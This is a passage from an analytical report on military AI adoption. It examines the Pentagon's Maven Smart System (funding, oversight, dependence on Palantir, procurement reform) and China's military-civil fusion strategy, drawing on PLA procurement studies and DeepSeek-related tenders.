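Accounts disagree about when Maven became a program of record, meaning a programme with its own continuing line in the defence budget. Much of the confusion comes from the name, which two programmes share. Palantir said in 2024 that Project Maven had moved to the NGA, an intelligence agency, in 2023 and become a program of record there. The Maven Smart System did not become one until Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo on 9 March 2026.

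Feinberg wanted the Smart System to be a program of record by the end of September. He told officials to move its oversight from the NGA to the CDAO and its contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. He also moved the power to approve its security from the NGA to the Pentagon's research office. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* counts almost two dozen such instructions.

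In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, Probasco gave a practical reason for the change. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services.) She said the services do not organise training and maintenance for a tool until they see that it is a program of record. Without that status, Maven had no formal training, although tens of thousands of people were already using it.

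The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that the change took full effect. In August an official would say only that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). An anonymous source told Vincent that the new director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post by late November (*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running the programme.

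The budget line that pays for the Maven Smart System had about $240 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion, over $1.5 billion of it to expand access to Maven, and it plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). But Congress began fiscal 2027 with another stopgap, which freezes spending until 11 December, according to Hadley's *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (2026). In mid-November a Senate committee was still drafting the full-year bill. Unless the Pentagon has found money elsewhere, Maven has been running at roughly last year's rate, held up by a late budget as it was in 2022. The Smart System may therefore be a program of record, but it does not yet have the settled funding that makes that status valuable.

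### Users and military benefit

A hundred thousand users is strong evidence that the Pentagon has distributed the software widely, but weaker evidence of adoption, because an account holder may log in every hour or once a year. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that since 1 October the Marine Corps has told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts. Any increase after that date will be harder to interpret, because it may reflect the order as much as staff enthusiasm for the software.

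The best public evidence of Maven's benefits comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. Even a much smaller reduction in staff would be a big improvement. But the 2003 staff had a harder job than those in an exercise, because they faced a real enemy and the consequences of mistakes. Other things besides Maven had also changed in the twenty years since the invasion.

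Stanley said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure measures activity, and judging the benefit would require knowing how many of those targets the military could have struck without Maven, how many it identified correctly, and whether hitting them brought the war's aims closer. The Pentagon has published no such comparison. Stanley acknowledged that the department was good at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains for a war lasting 90 or 180 days. Faster targeting could make that problem worse because it uses up munitions sooner.

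Feinberg promised that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", but the system was already being used in war. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that there were "probably a lot of flaws" in its security, given the rush, but offered no example. In May 2025 Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half, to 46 people, which leaves fewer outsiders to check the claims of the people who run and sell the system.

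The other worry is dependence on Palantir. The same former official said that if Maven becomes the main command platform across the services, "that would lock them in for a decade." In August 2026 Feinberg ordered officials to find up to $243.9 million for Palantir services through March 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* that he did not name the products but said the work was improving munitions production. An official said the department writes similar memos for other companies but declined to name any.

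The Pentagon has some protection because it owns the data in Maven, and the 2027 request includes money for other companies to build applications on the platform. Replacing the language model inside Maven also proved feasible this year, but replacing Palantir would be much harder because commands have built their daily routines around its software. The Pentagon has come close to a single supplier for Maven through a series of smaller decisions. These gave rivals less to challenge than JEDI, for which the Pentagon tried to choose one supplier in a single large contest and the loser could go to court.

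### Is the Pentagon still as slow as Scharre says?

Maven supports Scharre's criticism in one respect. Even with the deputy secretary's backing from the start, nearly nine years passed between Work's memo and Feinberg's, or about six if one counts to the NGA's 2023 programme instead. A project without such backing would have had worse prospects.

But most of Maven's growth among troops came between 2024 and 2026, before the Smart System had settled funding. Probasco thinks it grew so fast because it had "very little structure", and that making it a program of record earlier would have slowed it down. If she is right, a popular tool can spread on flexible contracts before it crosses the valley of death, though with patchy training and testing. Maven is the Pentagon's greatest AI success, however, so this one case can't show that ordinary projects now cross the valley.

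The military's use of Claude is also hard to reconcile with Scharre's estimate that the military is five to ten years behind the frontier. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT, that they would bring Claude to classified networks, and the military was using it in combat operations by early 2026. Scharre's estimate may still describe the average unit, but targeting staff at the major commands are clearly not that far behind.

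The Pentagon's buying rules have changed too. In March 2025 Hegseth made a faster procedure the default for software. Under it, a programme can start with a short statement of needs but must deliver something useful within a year. That August he abolished the joint process for approving requirements. In November he announced that executives overseeing whole portfolios would replace the managers of narrower groups of programmes. These executives would have more freedom to move money from failing projects to better ones, and would favour commercial products. Under a January 2026 strategy, the military was to receive the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. In February the Pentagon began placing business executives inside its procurement system to find and remove delays.

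These reforms directly address Scharre's complaint about requirements and slow contracts, and they show that the Pentagon's habits are not permanent. Most are too recent to have produced much evidence about ordinary programmes. They also change little about the budget, because only Congress can pass it on time or let an office spend research money on upkeep. Another obstacle, according to Mazol, is that the Pentagon is short of secure computing power because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. New contract rules will not fix this shortage, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for money to build its own data centres.

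## China's military-civil fusion strategy

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's strategy of making civilian firms, universities and technology serve the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and making military technology serve the economy. It addresses a problem the Pentagon also faces, which is that civilians develop much of the AI the military wants.

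### From Deng to Xi

The policy began as a way for the arms industry to help the civilian economy, rather than the reverse. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, which would also make their factories more efficient. Chinese leaders called this civil-military integration. In their CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) date the "fusion" strategy to Hu Jintao in 2007.

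Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the party created a central commission for it with Xi as chairman. The commission could in principle settle disputes that lower-level bodies could not, because the PLA's local rules do not bind civilian officials and provinces cannot change PLA procurement. In CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai see the commission as a sign of weakness, because Chinese leaders created it after decades of reform had achieved little.

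In October 2017 Xi told the PLA to speed up "intelligentisation", the Chinese term for using AI and related technologies in war, as CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* recounts. Officials have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in recent years, at least in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the strategy's goals.

### Contracts, laboratories and money

Contracts are the strategy's most direct instrument. Since 2015 the PLA has put more of its tenders on public websites, where civilian firms can find them and bid. Firms that deliver what they promised may later receive invitations to non-public tenders, which can pay better than civilian work. Registered suppliers also receive subsidies.

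A firm needs a special licence to develop or make advanced weapons, and only about 1,000 private firms held one in 2016. When Kania and Laskai wrote, companies with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong or Macau, could not get the licences they needed to participate fully in military-civil fusion, however good their products were. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 moved its stock listing from the United States to China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

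The military also draws on universities. Seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, have worked for it for decades, and several hundred more have some military funding, students or research. Companies share laboratories with state arms makers. Baidu, the search-engine company, had one with the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, and their joint work reportedly included AI for command and control.

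The state also invests in firms involved in fusion. By 2021, officials and companies had set up more than 35 funds for these firms, with a combined target of about $68.5 billion. That is far more than the Defense Innovation Unit or In-Q-Tel has to spend, but some funds seem to have raised less than they claimed, and others did not spend what they had. Kania and Laskai also suspect that some of the money went back to the state-owned arms makers, which would have strengthened the companies that fusion was supposed to expose to competition.

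Officials also want common technical standards so that the PLA can use civilian parts and data without redesigning them. In practice, much of the strategy consists of local schemes in industrial parks and development zones, which remain inconsistent.

The PLA's closest copy of an American institution is a "rapid-response small group" in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry. The science commission of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, created the group to find commercial technology with military uses. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese commentators called it China's version of the Defense Innovation Unit. The PLA has also held prize contests modelled on those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Chinese experts also apply the phrase "military-civil fusion" to the United States, which they think has achieved more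 of it than any other country.

### Can a Chinese company refuse?

In the same conversation, Scharre said that Chinese employees who wrote an open letter against working with the government, as Google's staff did, would go to jail. His book also describes how the party's spending on surveillance built up Chinese AI companies and "tied them close to government", in a passage King quotes. The large American companies, by contrast, are "independent centers of power". Scharre still calls the contest even, because the PLA must also find commercial technology, get it through its own bureaucracy and work out how to use it.

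American officials have gone much further. Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China must share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese firms and researchers must do so "under penalty of law".

Kania and Laskai found no such law. The party's constitution has mentioned fusion since October 2017, but only in a list of strategies for party members to carry out. The National Defence Law of 1997 and the National Security Law of 2015 give citizens and companies broad duties to protect the country, which officials could interpret as a duty to help the PLA. A law specifically on fusion had been on the legislature's agenda since 2012 but had made little progress by 2020. Chinese experts complained that the lack of such a law was holding the strategy back.

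Kania and Laskai accept that when the party badly wants a particular technology, it does not need a law because it can apply pressure outside the courts, but they doubt that pressure can do more than that. A modern weapon may contain tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and the state can't coerce all of them into good work every day. Software may be easier to seize, since one copy of the code is enough, but that copy would soon be out of date because software needs frequent updates once troops are using it, as Maven's did.

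Companies can also stall. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it printed the data out on paper. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. These cases suggest that companies have some room to resist civilian regulators, but they might be more cautious about resisting the PLA. The state has also become harsher since then, fining Didi about $1.2 billion in July 2022 for breaking data laws.

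Pence and Pompeo were therefore right that a Chinese company would struggle to resist a determined demand, but wrong to present such demands as normal. Chinese experts estimate that only about 2 per cent of the country's private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. Kania and Laskai blame the low share on state-owned arms makers that guard their monopolies, as well as on licensing, secrecy rules and the better money in civilian markets. American start-ups make many similar complaints about the Pentagon.

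The 2 per cent figure is now old, and whether the best AI firms take part matters more. In April 2023, Kania told a congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's plan to catch up with and surpass the United States (*The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, 2023). Major Jonathon Lee concludes that it has sped up the PLA's modernisation (*The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, 2025). Both views could be true even if firms have no legal duty to take part.

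### What the PLA's purchases show

Purchasing records are a better test of the strategy than speeches, and researchers at CSET have analysed them more than once. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) draws on 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned arms makers published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. These included 18,354 public contracts for equipment of every kind. The researchers searched the contract names for words such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", removed false matches, and found 343 contracts related to AI or autonomy, or 1.9 per cent of the public contracts.

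The 343 contracts named 273 suppliers, of which 166 (61 per cent) were private companies. The study also gives 61 per cent as the private companies' share of the contracts, and the two shares are probably close because most suppliers won only one contract. Two-thirds of the private companies had been founded since 2010, and most had fewer than 50 employees. The contracts were generally small, averaging about $240,000 among those with a published price. About a third were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, and nearly a fifth were for intelligence and surveillance.

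The buyers were often outside the PLA. The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned maker of rockets and missiles, placed 82 of the orders, more than any branch of the armed forces. A private firm in this sample might therefore have been supplying a component to a state company that remained in charge of the finished weapon.

For the 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They identified 1,560 winners and analysed the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 (72 per cent) were companies that reported no state ownership, which the researchers call nontraditional vendors. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. That is 27 per cent of all the notices and, judging by the averages the study gives, a little under half of the contracts won by the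 338.

State-owned companies are still well ahead by contract value. Among the 338, they won $242.9 million, or 63 per cent of the value of contracts with a published price, while nontraditional vendors won 26 per cent. The average state-owned company's contract was more than four times as large as the average nontraditional vendor's. State-owned CETC won 90 contracts, while the most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20.

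iFlytek Digital also shows how loose the category is. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its owners after the separation. The parent company has links to the state's Chinese Academy of Sciences. The researchers classified companies by what they say about their own ownership, and they expect that many nontraditional vendors have less visible ties to the state.

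Some of these firms have gone beyond small software jobs. A former designer at a state aircraft institute founded Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying the PLA with a complete military system. Tengden still relied on public money and expertise from the state arms industry, much as the strategy is meant to work.

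The two studies measured private participation differently, so the difference between their figures, 61 and 72 per cent, does not show a rise. The first counted every supplier and the second only repeat winners, and they defined both AI and private ownership differently. The second study's definition of AI was broad enough to include data processing and virtual-reality platforms. The number of notices in its data grew from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

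Public tenders are also incomplete. About a quarter of all records in the 2020 collection were confidential or secret, and Fedasiuk and colleagues left any AI contracts among those out of their count. They think the most expensive AI projects are probably classified. Historically, only state-owned companies could compete for most major weapons contracts, so the public records probably overstate private firms' share of spending. The records also do not establish that fusion brought these firms into military work. China's technology industry grew enormously in the same years, and some of the firms might have sought military customers anyway.

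### DeepSeek, purges and complaints from inside

Newer tenders name particular AI models, such as those from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose leading models anyone can download and run. The PLA was openly using DeepSeek's models by March 2025, reportedly for non-combat duties, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). That month, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a practice ground for attacking and defending networks, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* quotes the notice, which lists "intelligent attack" among the required functions.

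*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. The documents are a small share of the notices on the website where they appeared, which posts around 25,000 a day. Reuters reported in the Taipei Times (2025) that it could not verify all of the tenders.

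Freely available models also change the argument about compulsion, because the PLA can use DeepSeek's models without the company's consent. DeepSeek can't practically withdraw a copy already running on a military network. With these models, the PLA therefore has no equivalent of the Pentagon's worry that Anthropic might disable Claude. It still needs contractors to adapt the models to its own data and equipment.

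Shanxi 100 Trust, a private firm with 266 employees and clearance for classified projects, had won some of the largest DeepSeek contracts. On 8 February 2026, the PLA banned it from all military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. In *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push*, Sun (2026) concludes that the number of contracts is a poor guide to what the PLA can do. However, the PLA did catch the firm, and the penalty notice does not establish that the systems the firm had already delivered were bad.

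The ban came during a long purge of the PLA's leadership. In its December 2024 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon counted at least 15 senior officers and defence executives who had lost their posts in the second half of 2023. It judged that corruption may have disrupted the PLA's progress towards its 2027 goals. By March 2026, more than 100 generals and lieutenant generals had been removed, according to a CSIS database that Sun cites. Many cases involved corruption in procurement.

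Sun suspects that the purge has helped private firms, because it broke up the relationships through which state companies won their contracts. Kania and Laskai's earlier finding that graft and familiarity seem to have kept commanders buying from state companies, even when private ones may have had something better, gives this some support. But officers who have seen their superiors purged over procurement may become afraid to approve anything unusual. Tenders naming DeepSeek increased during 2025 while the purge went on, so it has at least not stopped the PLA from ordering AI.

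Chinese experts are fairly open about the difficulties. John Lee writes in *Overtaking on the Curve* that most seem to think the PLA is far from any revolutionary use of AI and still struggling to reform its institutions. Researchers at a PLA artillery academy have written that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small autonomous vehicles. The more compact V3 suits them better, but it reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Others complain that tests of the models used too few cases to be informative, or warn that attackers could exploit the openly published code.

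The PLA also lacks combat data. Fedasiuk and colleagues note that its inexperience has made some data hard to get, such as the radar signatures a weapon needs to recognise its target. Scharre describes the same peacetime problem in the history of aircraft carriers, and contracts with civilian firms cannot solve it. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, adds that the PLA may not have enough technically skilled staff, and that its centralised command may make poor use of software meant to help officers decide.

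### Comparing the two militaries

The two militaries' AI contracts and suppliers can be compared only roughly, because both countries publish some purchases and hide others, and neither labels AI consistently. CSET's *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts* explains that AI contracts in American records are spread across the standard industry codes, so experts have to sort them by hand. A fair comparison of how many young private firms each military buys from would need one definition of AI for both sets of records.

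Fedasiuk and colleagues estimate that the PLA spends between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI. For the Pentagon, they cite estimates of $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. They judge that the two militaries spend about the same. They treat $1.6 billion as a minimum for the PLA, but it appears to come from applying AI's 1.9 per cent share of public contracts to an equipment budget of about $86 billion. That assumes AI contracts are as large as other contracts and as common among secret purchases as among public ones. If AI contracts were smaller than average, the true figure could be below $1.6 billion.

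There isn't enough public evidence to compare how much the US and Chinese militaries use AI in the field. The Pentagon publishes imperfect user numbers, and more than 1.3 million of its staff had used GenAI.mil by May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). The PLA has published nothing similar. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul reviewed thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for AI in every domain of war, including software that helps commanders make decisions and tools that combine data from many sensors. Requests and contract awards show what units wanted and who agreed to supply it, but not whether soldiers used it.

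Performance in war is even harder to judge. American forces have used Maven in combat, but the PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so even its own commanders cannot know how well their AI would work in one.
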